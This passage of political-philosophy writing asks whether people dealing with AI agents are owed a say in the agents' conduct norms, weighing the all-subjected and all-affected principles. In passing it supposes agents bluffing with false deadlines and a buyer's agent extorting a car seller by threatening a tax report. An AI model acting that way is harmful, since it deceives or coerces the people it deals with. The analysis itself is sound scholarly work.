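A shopper who accepts the price of a washing machine has to pay it, even if a cheaper one turns up the next morning. The contract resembles subjection in that it excludes a reason that would otherwise have counted. But the duty comes from the shopper's own promise and goes no further, so the shop cannot later require the shopper to buy a dryer as well.

Contract law determines what counts as acceptance and when a buyer may cancel, and the state claims that it binds shoppers whether or not they like it. The state, not the shop, therefore owes shoppers a say in making that law. The shop's norm that its agent should mention the extended warranty twice is not part of contract law and does not oblige the shopper to do anything.

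Some contracts leave more for one side to decide later. Suppose the shopper also buys a five-year service plan whose terms the shop may change. The shop can then make new demands, such as a service every six months, and will expect the shopper to meet them. It has something like the marketplace's authority on a small scale, although the law may limit the changes it can make. Contracts differ by degree in how much they leave open, so no sharp line separates a shopper who has made a promise from a subject who must follow rules.

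### Reply times and other manners

People can face binding rules without being under anyone's authority. Jumping a bus queue breaks no law, but others will disapprove. Beckman mentions that offering a neighbour money to mow the lawn can also break a social norm. He accepts that such norms give people binding reasons but denies that anyone has a democratic claim to a say in them. Nobody decided that jumping a queue is rude, so there is no decision to take part in, and nobody claims the authority to make the rule.

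A developer's decision about its AI agents could change manners, whereas nobody decided that burping at dinner is rude. Suppose a developer sets its agents to follow up an enquiry after 24 hours and to treat another day's silence as a refusal. If agents came to send most enquiries, sellers who took three days to answer would lose sales. After a while, people might think a slow reply rude, even between humans.

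This removes only part of Beckman's case for excluding social norms. The company chose the timing, but a social norm exists only once people share the attitude behind it, and no company can decide whether they do. The company also doesn't claim that anybody ought to reply within a day, so a seller who answers late loses a sale but doesn't disobey the company.

In Beckman's example of a dinner party, the guests discover that they follow conflicting rules of etiquette and agree on a common set while the host is away from the table. They expect the host to comply, so the host can fairly object to having had no say. A developer that merely sets a timer is unlike these guests, but it would be more like them if it published a code on how promptly people should answer agents, had its agents rebuke anyone who broke the code, and persuaded some of the public that it was entitled to set such rules.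 Otherwise, people who want a say in the timing will have to appeal to how the developer's decision affects them.

### Power without a claim to obedience

If people are entitled to take part only when a power claims authority over them, then those who live under a power that rules by fear, and does not pretend to be entitled to obedience, have no such entitlement. Yet they are surely as entitled to democratic rule as anyone else. Beckman takes this "naked tyranny" objection from Wilson's *Making the All‐Affected Principle Safe for Democracy* (2022).

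Beckman accepts that his principle does not apply to such regimes. His extreme example is the Generalgouvernement, the part of Poland that Germany ruled by decree after the country's defeat in 1939. Germany aimed to exterminate some of the residents and exploit the rest, and Beckman thinks few if any of them accepted German authority. Drawing on Horatio Spector's work on law's claim to authority, he adds that officials who pursue such blatantly immoral policies cannot think of themselves as having moral authority. The Generalgouvernement was therefore not a de facto authority, and the people under it were not subjects in the sense his principle requires.

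He replies that a principle of inclusion determines only who should take part in an association that ought to be democratic. The powerful reasons to replace a tyranny with a legal order, and to make that order democratic, have to come from other parts of political morality. This is less callous than it sounds, because the people of occupied Poland needed the occupation to end, and a vote on its decrees would have been a poor substitute.

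The reply also applies to an agent that uses extortion. The buyer's agent that threatened to report the car seller to the tax office resembles Beckman's bank robbers, who don't claim to be morally entitled to what they demand. The seller needs the threats to stop, and a law against blackmail would do more to stop them than giving the seller a say in the agent's norms.

The reply is less convincing for people who are looking for a flat. Landlords have to choose tenants somehow, and nobody wants the choosing to stop. Applicants want fairer norms, and helping to make them is one way to get them. Beckman could say there is good reason to set up a body with authority over how landlords choose. But if landlords set up a trade body to regulate themselves, only the landlords would be subject to it. If the state made the rules, applicants would have a claim under his principle, because the state claims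 authority over them too.

A company with leverage also needs authority less than a government does. A government that nobody thought legitimate would have to watch people constantly, whereas landlords can get paperwork from applicants who don't believe they owe it. Beckman distinguishes complying with a rule from merely conforming to it, as when a pedestrian stops at a red light only because the traffic is heavy. Applicants who send their accounts to get a flat are also merely conforming, and landlords have no reason to want more from them.

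A marketplace could even give up authority that it claims. Instead of ordering traders to ship within three days, it could have its agent show slow traders' goods to fewer customers, without warnings or talk of violations. Traders would then have no order to disobey. Merely rewording the order would not be enough, because Beckman could fairly answer that authority depends on what the marketplace intends. Traders would still have to ship within three days to make a living there, but they would have lost their presumptive claim to a say in the time limit.

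That is hard to accept, which supports Poscharsky's view that being under claimed authority is sufficient to give someone a claim to take part, but that Beckman has not shown it to be necessary. Poscharsky leaves open whether coercion is also sufficient. Even if it is, the marketplace uses no force, so whether it coerced the traders would depend largely on where else they could sell.

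## Whether subjection is only one way of being affected

Traders seem to deserve a say in a marketplace's time limit whether the marketplace orders them to ship quickly or merely ranks slow sellers lower. This suggests that claiming authority over people may matter only because it is one of several ways to affect them seriously.

Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, come close to this conclusion. They reconstruct the all-subjected principle as sympathetically as they can, still find serious difficulties in it, and suggest the best remedy may be to treat it as a subset of the all-affected principle. Their earlier working paper, in Bowman's collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), goes through the possible meanings of "subject to the law".

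They write about states, but Beckman argues in the same collection that "law" in the principle should include the rules of companies and other associations, so the difficulties apply to these organizations too.

### What "subject to the law" could mean

Defenders of the all-subjected principle often recommend it as realistic because it seems to give the vote to roughly the people who already have it. Goodin and Arrhenius test whether it does. They first count people as subject to a law if a court could hold them answerable for breaking it. The likelihood of prosecution doesn't matter, since subjection would then depend partly on how the law affects people. A broader version also covers laws that give people powers, such as the power to make a valid will.

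Both versions depend on how one reads a law's conditions. In 1917 the United States required men aged 21 to 30 to register for military service. On a narrow reading, the law imposed a duty only on men of that age in the United States. On a wide reading, it imposed a conditional duty on everyone in the world, to register if they were male, aged 21 to 30 and living in the United States. A mixed reading is narrow about where a law applies and wide about its other conditions. For a Swedish law that makes drivers wear seat belts, the electorate would be drivers in Sweden on the narrow reading, everyone in the world on the wide reading, and everyone in Sweden on the mixed reading.

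| Reading | Who is subject to the seat-belt law | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Drivers in Sweden | People who never drive lose a vote they now have |
| Wide | Everyone in the world | The electorate becomes global |
| Mixed | Everyone in Sweden | It assumes the territorial limit that the principle should explain |

The mixed reading comes closest to existing practice, though it would add resident foreigners to the electorate. Its defenders still need a reason to treat place differently from every other condition. They can't appeal to the match with existing electorates if that match is also their evidence for the principle.

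The narrow reading gives uneven results. It would have given only women a vote on Saudi Arabia's former ban on women driving, which many people would welcome, but it would also have given only foreigners a vote on Britain's former rule that foreigners register with the police. *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle*, a 2023 reply to Abizadeh, rejects his use of the narrow reading and proposes that meeting either a narrow condition or a qualified form of the wide reading would be enough.

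Laws also outlast the vote that makes them, so people can become subject to them later. A 17-year-old American man will have to register for the draft within a year, whatever he does. A Swedish ban on residents running betting sites would apply to an Australian only if they moved to Sweden and then opened one. Goodin and Arrhenius think that people can be more or less subject to a law, but states usually give people a full vote or none.

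Defining subjection as exposure to coercion doesn't help much, because the Swedish authorities could shut down a site in Sweden that an Australian runs from home. Counting only people to whom a significant proportion of a state's laws apply, as Miller suggests, doesn't help either. Parliament can put the same duties into one long statute or twenty short ones, and a few laws with heavy penalties may matter more to someone than hundreds of others. Goodin and Arrhenius see no way to decide which laws matter without asking how much those laws affect people.

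Their most damaging example is a law on water pollution. On the narrow reading, the law binds only people who might pollute, so they get a vote and the people who drink the water don't. The wide reading gives the people who drink the water a vote too, but only because they might pollute one day, when the obvious reason to include them is that the water might poison them.

The norms of AI agents raise the same difficulty. A norm on bluffing governs buyers' agents, and perhaps the companies that deploy them. A wide reading of subjection would include the car seller as someone who might one day deploy such an agent, but that has nothing to do with why the seller objects to bluffing.

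Some decisions don't involve a rule. Goodin and Arrhenius mention going to war and leaving a treaty, and people should presumably control these decisions for the same reason they should control the law. A developer that replaces one model with another may likewise change how every landlord's agent treats tenants without rewriting any rule.

Many of these objections work only if the principle should match existing practice. A defender could reply that existing electorates are wrong, as many were when women could not vote. The pollution example is harder to answer this way, because excluding the people who drink the polluted water seems unjust whatever states do now.

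Even if subjection is a way of being affected, that may not be the only reason it matters. Goodin and Arrhenius allow that it may be a morally special effect, and that a strict defender of the all-subjected principle could call it the only effect that counts. That defender could agree that subjection is an effect and still exclude everyone who isn't subject. Counting subjection as an effect therefore changes who has a claim only if some other effects count as well.

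### Rules that cover everyone in the world

Some laws forbid an act no matter who commits it or where. The USA PATRIOT Act prohibits anyone anywhere from giving terrorists material support, and states have long claimed the right to try any pirate. Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Subjected, Worldwide* (2016) that people all over the world are already subject to such laws. According to Beckman, Goodin concluded that a state with such laws must let everyone subject to them vote on them, including foreigners it will never prosecute. If Goodin is right, the all-subjected principle gives the vote to far more people than its defenders suppose.

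Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, accepts this result but denies that it is an objection. A state that makes laws for foreigners without giving them a say governs them undemocratically, even if other ideals justify doing so. It can avoid the problem by not making such laws. Under Goodin's possible-effects version of the all-affected principle, it couldn't avoid the problem even by making no laws, because the laws it might have made could have affected everyone.

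Beckman replies that a state can word a law universally without claiming authority over everyone. States claim the right to try pirates only for acts in international waters. Sweden's law on sexual offences against children covers offences committed abroad, but Sweden prosecutes only suspects who are present there. More generally, Beckman thinks people are subject to a legal system only if its institutions can determine that its law applies to them, and the wording of a statute doesn't show whether they can.

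Beckman's example is Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. In 1998, while Pinochet was in London, Spain issued an international warrant for his arrest. The British authorities detained him, British courts judged the Spanish request, and the British government eventually released him on health grounds. Beckman concludes that Pinochet was subject to Britain's authority, not Spain's, although Spanish law claimed jurisdiction over him.

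Beckman takes a similar view of foreign banks that paid large American penalties for breaking sanctions. The banks wanted to keep access to the American market, which gave them a strong reason to pay but did not put them under American authority. The European Union made it illegal for companies to comply with some American sanctions. On this view, the banks resemble applicants who send landlords their financial records to get a flat.

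The reply doesn't remove every complaint. Goodin and Arrhenius point out that a state is presumptuous when it claims to bind people over whom it has no authority, and doubly so if it gives them no vote. But the state can best answer that complaint by withdrawing its claim, whereas someone who really is subject to a rule may have to live with it and so has more need of a say.

A company's conduct norms can have the same universal form, "whoever deals with our agent will be treated this way". "Whoever asks for the buyer's price limit will get no answer" covers every seller in the world but gives none of them a duty, so even Goodin's way of reading laws would not make them subject to it. "Whoever deals with our agent must reply within a day", however, purports to impose a duty. Extending Goodin's approach to companies would make everyone who might deal with the agent subject to that norm, including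 people who never will.

Under Beckman's approach, whether a company's rule subjects a particular person to it would depend on whether the company can settle that the rule binds that person. A company whose agent emails a car seller can't settle this, because courts where the seller lives would decide whether the seller owes anyone a reply. A marketplace can settle it within its own site, where it can rule that a trader shipped late and suspend the account. Its accounts are a kind of territory, so the rule "whoever sells here must ship within three days" subjects the people who sell there but not everyone who might. This comparison is an inference from Beckman's argument about states, and it is limited because a state can overrule a marketplace inside that territory.

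### Rules borrowed from elsewhere

A company may also run its agents on norms that somebody else wrote. Andrić objects to the all-subjected principle with an example in which a state does something similar. Bureaucracia has a detailed traffic code. Instead of writing its own, Lazyland passes a law that makes Bureaucracia's code valid in Lazyland too, which lawyers call a norm of referral. Bureaucracia plans to vote on a speed limit for its highways, and the people of Lazyland oppose the limit.

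The new limit would legally bind drivers in Lazyland, so the all-subjected principle seems to give them a vote in Bureaucracia. Andrić thinks this is clearly wrong, because the people of Bureaucracia are governing themselves and don't claim to govern anyone else. Similarly, if someone decides to buy whatever hat a neighbour buys, the neighbour may still choose a hat without consulting them.

Someone could object that only Lazyland's own law binds its drivers, and that the foreign code just fills in the details. Andrić replies that lawyers in Lazyland would treat the foreign rules as binding too. In a democracy, those rules would need authority from the people even if they bound drivers only indirectly. A judge's sentence needs that authority too, although it binds people only because another law empowers the judge.

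A principle based on coercion might avoid this case, because Bureaucracia does not enforce anything in Lazyland. In an extended version, Bureaucracia's police patrol Lazyland's highways and fine speeding drivers under an agreement for international administrative assistance, in which one state's officials act at another's request. Bureaucracia, which made the speed limit, now coerces Lazyland's drivers. Andrić still thinks they have no claim to vote on the limit, though they should have a say in whether Lazyland keeps its law of referral and its agreement about the police.

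Andrić also considers giving a vote only to people who are normally subject to a state's decisions. This rule would exclude Lazyland's drivers, but it would also wrongly exclude them if Bureaucracia imposed its code and sent its police uninvited. The drivers would then have a good claim to a say, even though Bureaucracia does not normally govern them.

Companies could set up something similar with AI agents. Suppose a marketplace adopts a developer's published code for sellers, including any later changes. The developer's model, running on the developer's computers, warns and suspends traders who break it. The developer later adds a rule that every listing needs a photograph. The traders resemble Lazyland's drivers, and the agent resembles the visiting police. If the parallel holds, the traders should complain to the marketplace and have no claim to a say in the developer's code.

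But the people of Lazyland chose to borrow the foreign code, and Andrić relies heavily on that choice. The marketplace made the choice for the traders, but that alone may not give them a claim against the developer. If a dictator in Lazyland had adopted the code, the drivers would have a serious complaint against the dictator and no good way to get rid of the code, but it isn't obvious that they could demand a vote in Bureaucracia.

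A more important difference is that the people of Bureaucracia drive under their own speed limit, so letting foreigners vote on it would reduce their control over their own roads. A developer that writes rules for other companies' traders isn't governing itself, so that reason for excluding the traders doesn't apply. The developer is more like a Bureaucracia that writes a separate traffic code and sells it to foreign governments. It may still want control over its product, but that is a commercial interest, not the interest in self-government that Andrić's argument protects.

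Lazyland can also repeal any part of the code it borrowed. A deployer can often change an agent's instructions, but it can't override OpenAI's root rules without switching to another developer's model. Even if traders persuaded the marketplace to drop one of those rules, the marketplace might be unable to do so.

The parallel fits the tenant's case even less well. A speed limit in Lazyland is addressed to the drivers who must follow it. When a landlord adopts a model that flags irregular incomes as suspicious, the agent applies that norm to applicants who aren't its addressees and may never learn of it. Andrić asks whether being subject to a borrowed rule is enough to give someone a claim to a say, but these applicants may not be subject to the norm at all. Their claim would then have to rest on how the norm affects them.

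### Andrić's later defence

Andrić's 2020 article concludes that there are strong reasons to reject the all-subjected principle unless someone finds a better version. His 2022 paper in Bowman's collection defends the principle with an argument about the meaning of democracy. It starts from a platitude, that democracy is government of the people by the same people, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A group ought to be entitled to govern a group if and only if the two have exactly the same members.
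2. Democratic government works through democratic decisions, so the same condition applies to making democratic decisions over a group.
3. Democratic decision-making gives every member of the deciding group equal rights to participate. A group therefore ought to be entitled to decide if and only if it consists of exactly the people who ought to be entitled to take part.
4. A person therefore ought to be entitled to take part in a decision if and only if the decision is made over that person.

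If governing people means binding or coercing them, the conclusion is the all-subjected principle.

The derivation has a small gap. Let A be the people who decide, B the people they govern and P the people who should be entitled to take part. The premises imply that A = B exactly when A = P. If the right group is deciding, both equations hold, so P = B. If the wrong group is deciding, neither holds, and P could be almost any group. Suppose a marketplace's managers make rules for themselves and 10,000 traders. The premises then imply that the managers should not decide alone, but they don't imply that the traders should join them. Andrić needs to add that who should take part depends on whom the decision governs, regardless of who makes it. Supporters of either principle could accept that.

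The same argument would yield the all-affected principle if it started from the platitude that people in a democracy determine their own affairs, and if determining someone's affairs meant affecting their interests. Andrić therefore has to show that self-government is the better starting point. He thinks it is natural to read "governing people" as binding or coercing them, but a stretch to read "determining their affairs" as affecting their interests.

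He also compares four decisions by one state that affect its neighbour's citizens. It may subsidise either its metal or its timber industry, a choice that affects the neighbour's trade. It may replace a church that the neighbour's pilgrims hold sacred with housing. It may go to war with the neighbour, or build factories whose smoke will blow across the border. The decisions about subsidies and the church seem to be the state's own business, as the all-subjected principle implies, but the decisions about war and the factories seem to support the all-affected principle.

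Andrić replies that the war would be just as wrong if the neighbour's citizens had a vote and the larger country outvoted them, so their lack of a say can't be what makes it wrong. The reply works against the view that the war is wrong only because they were excluded, but it doesn't show that excluding them was harmless. A law that enslaved a minority would also be wrong if the minority had voted on it, and nobody infers that the minority needed no vote. If Andrić's test disproved claims based on effects, it would disprove claims based on subjection too. Supporters of votes in proportion to stakes could add that the smaller country might have won the vote with votes weighted that way.

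Another objection is that one vote among millions gives a person almost no control, so a vote can't make anyone self-governing. Andrić answers that the group is self-governing, rather than each individual in it. Critics then ask why the group would stop governing itself if it left out one person. He replies that such a group would be at best incompletely self-governing, much as an exam with one wrong answer is not fully correct.

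Andrić's two papers are consistent only if governing people means more than binding or coercing them. In the later paper, self-government supports the all-subjected principle, while in the earlier one it is the reason to deny Lazyland's drivers the vote that the principle would give them. His remark that the people of Bureaucracia do not presume to govern Lazyland suggests that governing people may also require claiming authority over them, which is close to Beckman's definition of a subject. On that reading, Lazyland's drivers are subject to Lazyland, which decides whether the foreign code applies there, so the case is no longer a counterexample to the principle.

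Beckman's version therefore seems the best candidate for a separate all-subjected principle. Andrić leaves open which version is best. He also admits that an opponent can accept his claim about the word "democracy" and support some related ideal instead. An argument about what democracy means can't rule out a moral claim to participate based on being affected. For example, a car seller who wants a say in a norm on bluffing has no particular reason to care whether that say is called democratic.

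### What turns on the answer for counterparties

The dispute matters least to traders who depend on a marketplace and to tenants who already live under a landlord's house rules. They are subject to rules that affect them seriously, so either principle supports a presumptive claim. It matters much more to the maintainer, the car seller and the person looking for a flat. If only subjects have a claim, these three ordinarily have none, and there is even a presumptive reason to keep them out, because people who aren't subject to a rule can take control of it away from those who are. Goodin and Arrhenius illustrate this with South Africa under apartheid, where only non-black people could vote on laws that governed only black people.

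If subjection is just one kind of serious effect, the applicant still has a claim even though the norm directs software. A marketplace also couldn't cancel its traders' claims by replacing orders with rankings. But someone would then have to decide which effects are serious enough to support a claim, and that was already hard in the example of false deadlines.

One could also keep the principles separate and drop the word "only" from both. Either being subject to a law or being seriously affected by it would then be enough for a claim to a say in it. The pollution example supports this option at least as well as it supports merging the principles. It shows that people who aren't subject to a law may have such a claim, but not that subjects have one only because the law affects them.

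Merging the principles and keeping them as separate grounds give different answers when a rule binds people but hardly affects them. Suppose a marketplace requires traders to write their listing titles in lower case. If subjection matters only as an effect, the traders have only a tiny claim to a say in the rule, because obeying it hardly affects them. If subjection is a ground of its own, they have a presumptive claim simply because the marketplace tells them what to do. Insisting on a vote about capital letters seems odd, which favours Goodin and Arrhenius. It seems less odd if the marketplace also claims the right to issue any order it likes in future, since the traders then have a stake in who holds that power as well as in the rule about titles.

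## What each ground entitles a person to

Knowing that someone has a claim, as an affected person or as a subject, doesn't settle what they are entitled to. A marketplace that wanted to give its traders a say in the rule about listing titles could let them all vote on it, or invite comments and then make the decision itself. A trader might be entitled to either of these, or to something weaker, such as an answer when they complain.

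### A ladder of claims

A counterparty might claim any of six things, listed here roughly by how much control each gives them over a norm.

| Step | What the counterparty gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consideration | Whoever sets the norm weighs their interests | A developer counts the time that maintainers spend reading fault reports |
| Notice | They can find out what the norm is | A car seller can look up whether a buyer's agent may invent a deadline |
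| Complaint | They can object to an act or a norm, and somebody has to answer with reasons | A rejected applicant learns why, and a person reviews the decision |
| Refusal | They can stop an agent from contacting them, at tolerable cost | A maintainer opts out of messages from agents |
| Consultation | The company asks for their views first but keeps the decision | A marketplace asks a panel of traders about shipping times |
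| Equal vote | They make the decision together, with one vote each | The traders choose the shipping deadline |

Only consultation and an equal vote let a counterparty take part in making a norm, but they aren't always the most useful steps. A maintainer who can block every agent with one setting may not care who decides how agents write emails. The steps also support one another, since people can hardly complain about a norm they don't know about.

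Complaints can raise problems that votes and consultations miss. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that a majority may fail to notice a threat that falls mainly on a minority, and that a company running a consultation can keep awkward subjects off the agenda. They want people outside an AI company to be able to challenge its decisions, which they say requires that people can organise, that power is divided, and that some information is outside the company's control. Rejected applicants for flats would struggle to meet the first and third conditions, because they don't know one another and each sees only one refusal at a time. Power isn't divided if the team that wrote the norm also hears the complaints.

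*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* recommends focusing less on how to involve people in training AI and more on making AI accountable to the people it makes decisions about. Most people accept the decisions of unelected public health officials and car designers. The paper says this is because elected bodies oversee them indirectly and because they can give reasonable justifications, which others can contest. Both parts matter, so a complaints desk at a company that no public body oversees would meet only half of this standard.

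### What a say is for

How much say a person can claim depends on why having a say matters. Steingrüber and Baum distinguish instrumental reasons for giving people a say in AI's norms, which are about getting better outcomes, from non-instrumental reasons, which are about preventing illegitimate authority or coercion.

If a say matters because it protects people's interests, anyone affected has a claim, but any step that protects those interests satisfies the claim. Limiting an agent to one message per fault might protect a maintainer adequately, even if the maintainer had no part in setting the limit.

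Consideration alone is unreliable, however. Thomas Christiano, in *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), gives the usual reasons for letting people look after their own interests: people know their interests better than others do, have more incentive to protect them, and can learn from their mistakes. A developer might count the five minutes it takes to read a fault report but overlook the demand for a fix by Friday, which bothers the maintainer more. Consulting a few maintainers would reveal this, and a vote of all of them would add little.

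An equal vote also gives any one person little power to protect an interest. Suppose 10,001 traders vote on a shipping deadline. If each of the other 10,000 is equally likely to vote either way, one trader's vote decides the result about once in 125 votes. If each of the others has a 52% chance of wanting a longer deadline, it decides the result less than once in 300,000 votes. The vote may still protect traders as a group, but a good complaints process does more for a trader whose parcels were late because of a flood.

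If a say matters because it preserves autonomy or equal standing, these odds matter much less. A trader whom the marketplace consults still has to follow a rule that someone else chose. If the traders have equal votes, they answer to one another instead of to the marketplace, even though each of them rarely changes the result. Subjection matters more on this view, because the complaint is about taking orders from people who don't answer to you. A car seller who loses $150 to a bluff has a different grievance, because the seller wasn't under anyone's orders.

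Subjects are also entitled to notice, but for a different reason than affected people, who need to know a norm in order to guard against it. Nobody can fairly blame a trader for breaking a rule the trader had no way to read, even if the rule is harmless.

### Valentini's alternative to a single criterion

Valentini's doubts about the all-affected principle extend to the all-subjected principle. In *Who Should Decide*, she separates the questions of who should make a decision, how they should make it, and what they should choose. For example, a lecturer setting an exam should consider what the students could reasonably have learned and make the exam neither too easy nor too hard. These requirements concern how the lecturer should decide and what to choose, and they don't give the students any part in setting the exam.

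She also rejects the idea that democracy is an ultimate value that could settle who belongs in the electorate. She uses the word for a family of institutions with universal suffrage, free elections and roughly majority rule. People justify these institutions by other values, such as equality, stability and respect for rights, and where the institutions would only bring chaos, those values count against them. So we should consider general moral principles and feasibility as well as the purpose of the practice, which mattered in her example of hiring a lecturer.

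Valentini's main example is her own situation in 2016, when she was an Italian living in Britain with no vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union or in the American presidential election. Her exclusion from the referendum troubled her more, although she thinks the election affected her more, because she could leave Britain, as she later did, but could not escape the effects of an American presidency. Subjection doesn't separate the two cases well either, since both countries' laws forbid her to steal on their territory.

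She explains this partly by feasibility. Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, whereas a worldwide election for the American president would not be feasible. She also argues that Europeans had moved to Britain on the understanding that their rights would last, and Britain then changed the terms without giving them a say. She concedes that this second reason is debatable, since every member state had always had the right to leave.

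The same reasoning would distinguish between traders whom the two principles treat alike. If a marketplace where people used to handle late parcels introduces an agent that suspends accounts, a trader who built a business there before the change has a stronger complaint than one who joined last week knowing about the agent. Both are subject to the agent, and it may affect them equally. The marketplace could answer that its terms always allowed changes, which is about as good an answer as Britain's.

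Under her approach, much depends on who describes the practice. If the purpose of a buying agent is to get its principal a low price, sellers have no more place in writing its norms than job candidates have on a hiring committee. If the purpose of a market is to let both sides gain, sellers look more like members of the department. A developer will naturally prefer the first description, so her theory needs some independent way to choose between them. Feasibility depends less on how someone describes the practice. A developer can't consult everyone who might sell a car, but it can easily write to the maintainers of the thousand most widely used free software packages.

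Valentini also argues against basing a vote on claimed authority. A teacher claims authority over her pupils, and it would be absurd if that authority depended on letting them help set the exam. The example would be stronger if the pupils were adults. In another case, neighbours hold a referendum on an expensive scheme to beautify their street, and a resident who doesn't care for the scheme doesn't use her vote. Having had a vote doesn't seem to oblige her to pay. This shows that a vote isn't enough to make authority legitimate, but the all-subjected principle claims only that subjects should have one.

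### Influence without a vote

Defenders of the all-affected principle can accept much of this if having a say covers more than voting. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, holds that people should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions regularly or deeply affect their important interests. He includes companies and charities as well as governments. The maintainer, whom no single email affects deeply, has a stronger claim because regular effects also count.

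Fung ties claims to organisations and their continuing effects, so claims can begin and end. This is his answer to Goodin's worry about circularity. If two neighbouring towns govern themselves without harming each other, neither town's residents need a say in the other's affairs. If one town starts building power plants that blow toxins over the border, the other town's residents gain a claim. Similarly, car sellers need no influence over a developer whose models only answer its users' questions, but they may need some once those models start to bargain. A drawback of this approach is that some harm may occur before the claim arises, though Fung hopes such periods would be short.

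He sorts influence by whether people exercise it deliberately (active) or benefit from it without acting (passive), and by whether it works directly or through others. His example is a firm's decision about wages. The right-hand column, which applies his scheme to applicants for flats, is an inference.

| Kind of influence | Workers and wages | Applicants and landlords' demands for documents |
|---|---|---|
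| Active, direct | A worker bargains with the employer | A panel of tenants negotiates with the large landlords |
| Active, indirect | A worker votes for a politician who brings in a minimum wage | An applicant votes for a politician who limits what landlords may ask for |
| Passive, direct | Welfare benefits make a worker less dependent on the job | Plenty of empty flats make landlords less able to insist |
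| Passive, indirect | A worker lives in a community with strong pro-labour norms | Local opinion shames landlords who shut out freelancers |

Fung thinks that any one of these kinds of influence can satisfy the principle, although control over an organisation will usually need a mixture. This makes the principle far more practical, but perhaps too easy to satisfy. He says that people influence a decision when their interests or preferences have some causal effect on it. OpenAI asks its models to consider what third parties would probably want. If the models do so, every counterparty already has passive influence, and this lowest kind of influence would count as a say.

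Fung recognizes that dictators who fear an uprising also respond to their subjects, so he counts influence as democratic only if it passes some threshold and people share it fairly. He doesn't say what the threshold is. One plausible test is whether people would keep their influence if the company's attitude toward them changed. Applicants have an advantage when flats are empty, whatever the landlords think of them, but a developer can stop considering third parties with its next model.

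Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, also separates having influence from having a vote. He argues that everyone should have equal rights to vote, speak and organise, which states mostly have to guarantee. Beyond that, people should have more influence over decisions that more strongly affect their ability to develop and govern their own lives. For example, every citizen may have an equal right to schooling for their children, but parents get an extra voice through parent-teacher associations. Warren rejects weighting votes by people's stakes because he expects the public to see it as ranking citizens. He relies instead on powers that people use when something matters to them, including protest, lawsuits, advocacy groups and exit.

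Maintainers could use such powers without anyone's permission, for instance by sharing a list of agents they all refuse to deal with. Applicants would find it harder because, as Warren admits, powers that people have to activate for themselves favour those with money and standing. A landlords' association can attend every consultation about letting agents, but someone looking for a flat this month has no time to go, and by next month may have found one and lost interest.

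A chapter on political boundaries in *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024) also ties the kind of influence people should have to how they are affected, and reserves voting for people in a continuing relationship with a community. By that standard, only traders and sitting tenants could plausibly vote on agents' norms. The maintainer and the car seller would get a lesser form of influence.

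### Bargaining as a way of having a say

A car seller who haggles over the price already has a say in the decision. Christiano points out that people making a deal have a larger say than citizens do, though over a much smaller decision. He argues that voluntary agreements can satisfy the all-affected principle if they are fair, which requires both sides to have equal access to the relevant information, equal ability to negotiate, and an equal opportunity to refuse. He applies this requirement across all the deals in a person's life, so one bad bargain isn't necessarily unfair.

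If he is right, a seller who can bargain on fair terms doesn't need a vote on the other side's norms, as long as those norms leave the terms fair. A false deadline misinforms the seller, so the all-affected principle would support a ban on false deadlines more directly than a vote about them. Keeping a price limit secret is different because the seller can do the same. The gap between strong and weak agents is more worrying. Losing a few dollars once to a better agent is little to complain about, but people who can never afford a good agent will lose a little in nearly every deal.

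Christiano also describes a more basic problem than bad information. He thinks people should have power over an agreement in proportion to their stake in it, but in a free market the person with the most at stake often has the least power, because walking away would hurt them most. For example, a landlord with 2,000 flats at the same rent loses 0.05% of its rental income when one stands empty, while the applicant it turns away may have nowhere to live.

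For workers in a similar position, he considers four remedies. The state can redistribute resources so that workers can afford to refuse a job, regulate the terms of employment, or strengthen unions. Workers and managers can replace bargaining with joint decisions, as in German codetermination. The worse the disadvantage, the more say he thinks fairness requires. For applicants, this suggests first giving them more choice among landlords whose agents follow different norms, then limiting the documents landlords may demand, and turning to collective decisions only if those measures fail. A tolerable way to refuse can therefore take the place of stronger remedies, at least for people whose claim rests on being affected.

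### Sceptics about a democratic entitlement

Some critics of Abizadeh deny that coercing people gives them any right to take part. They argue that democratic requirements offer no practical guidance until we also consider other values, such as rights.

Valentini's example of an intruder at her flat, who is much like Miller's obnoxious neighbour, supports this argument. She thinks people have some rights whatever any group decides, and that force may be used to protect them. By this reasoning, we can't work out whether traders should have a say by counting how many a marketplace can suspend. We first have to know how far the marketplace is entitled to run its site as it likes.

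Abizadeh replies to Miller that the neighbour was entitled to take part in making the law of trespass. This reply is strongest where people reasonably disagree about what their rights are. Valentini has two objections to this kind of reply. First, she doubts that coercion is special, because an effect that removes someone's options can also damage their autonomy. If coercion matters only because it damages autonomy, the argument becomes a version of the all-affected principle and has the same difficulties. Second, she doubts that a vote preserves autonomy, because a minority that has to obey a rule it voted against has hardly governed itself.

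The second answer is hard to rebut for anyone who defends votes as a means of personal autonomy, but it weakens the argument from equal standing less. Valentini accepts that taking part can express people's equal status and give them a sense that an institution is theirs. She weighs these reasons against others, such as stability, so traders would have a good case for a vote in some marketplaces and a poor one in others.

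Another objection is that even if border controls are democratically illegitimate unless foreigners can take part in making them, it doesn't follow that they are wrong. Abizadeh's conclusion that states have no right to control their borders unilaterally depends on the further claim that whatever is democratically illegitimate is also impermissible or violates someone's rights. The critics deny this and call democratic legitimacy morally irrelevant. For example, a chess club whose captain picks the team alone may be undemocratic without wronging any of its players. If the critics are right, the fact that counterparties had no part in writing an agent's norms does not show that it is wrong for the agent to follow them.

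Abizadeh and the philosopher Maxime Lepoutre have both argued against this objection. Abizadeh's argument from autonomy suggests one way to close the gap. If coercion wrongs people unless they can take part in authorising it, then a democratically illegitimate law wrongs those it coerces. But this assumes that taking part is what justifies coercion, which brings back the problem of the outvoted minority. It also doesn't cover the maintainer or the car seller, because nobody has coerced them.

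The sceptics still allow many complaints about what a norm contains. Joseph Carens, in his chapter of *Membership within and beyond Borders*, argues that for immigration such complaints matter more than who decides. In his view, a democratic state may not strip temporary migrant workers of certain basic rights even if the workers agree to it, since desperate people will agree to almost anything. Similarly, if a panel of applicants for flats voted to let agents demand a year's rent in advance, because most of them could not get a flat otherwise, their consent would not make the demand fair. Some norms would therefore be ruled out before any consultation, leaving less for it to decide.

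### Fair treatment instead of a vote
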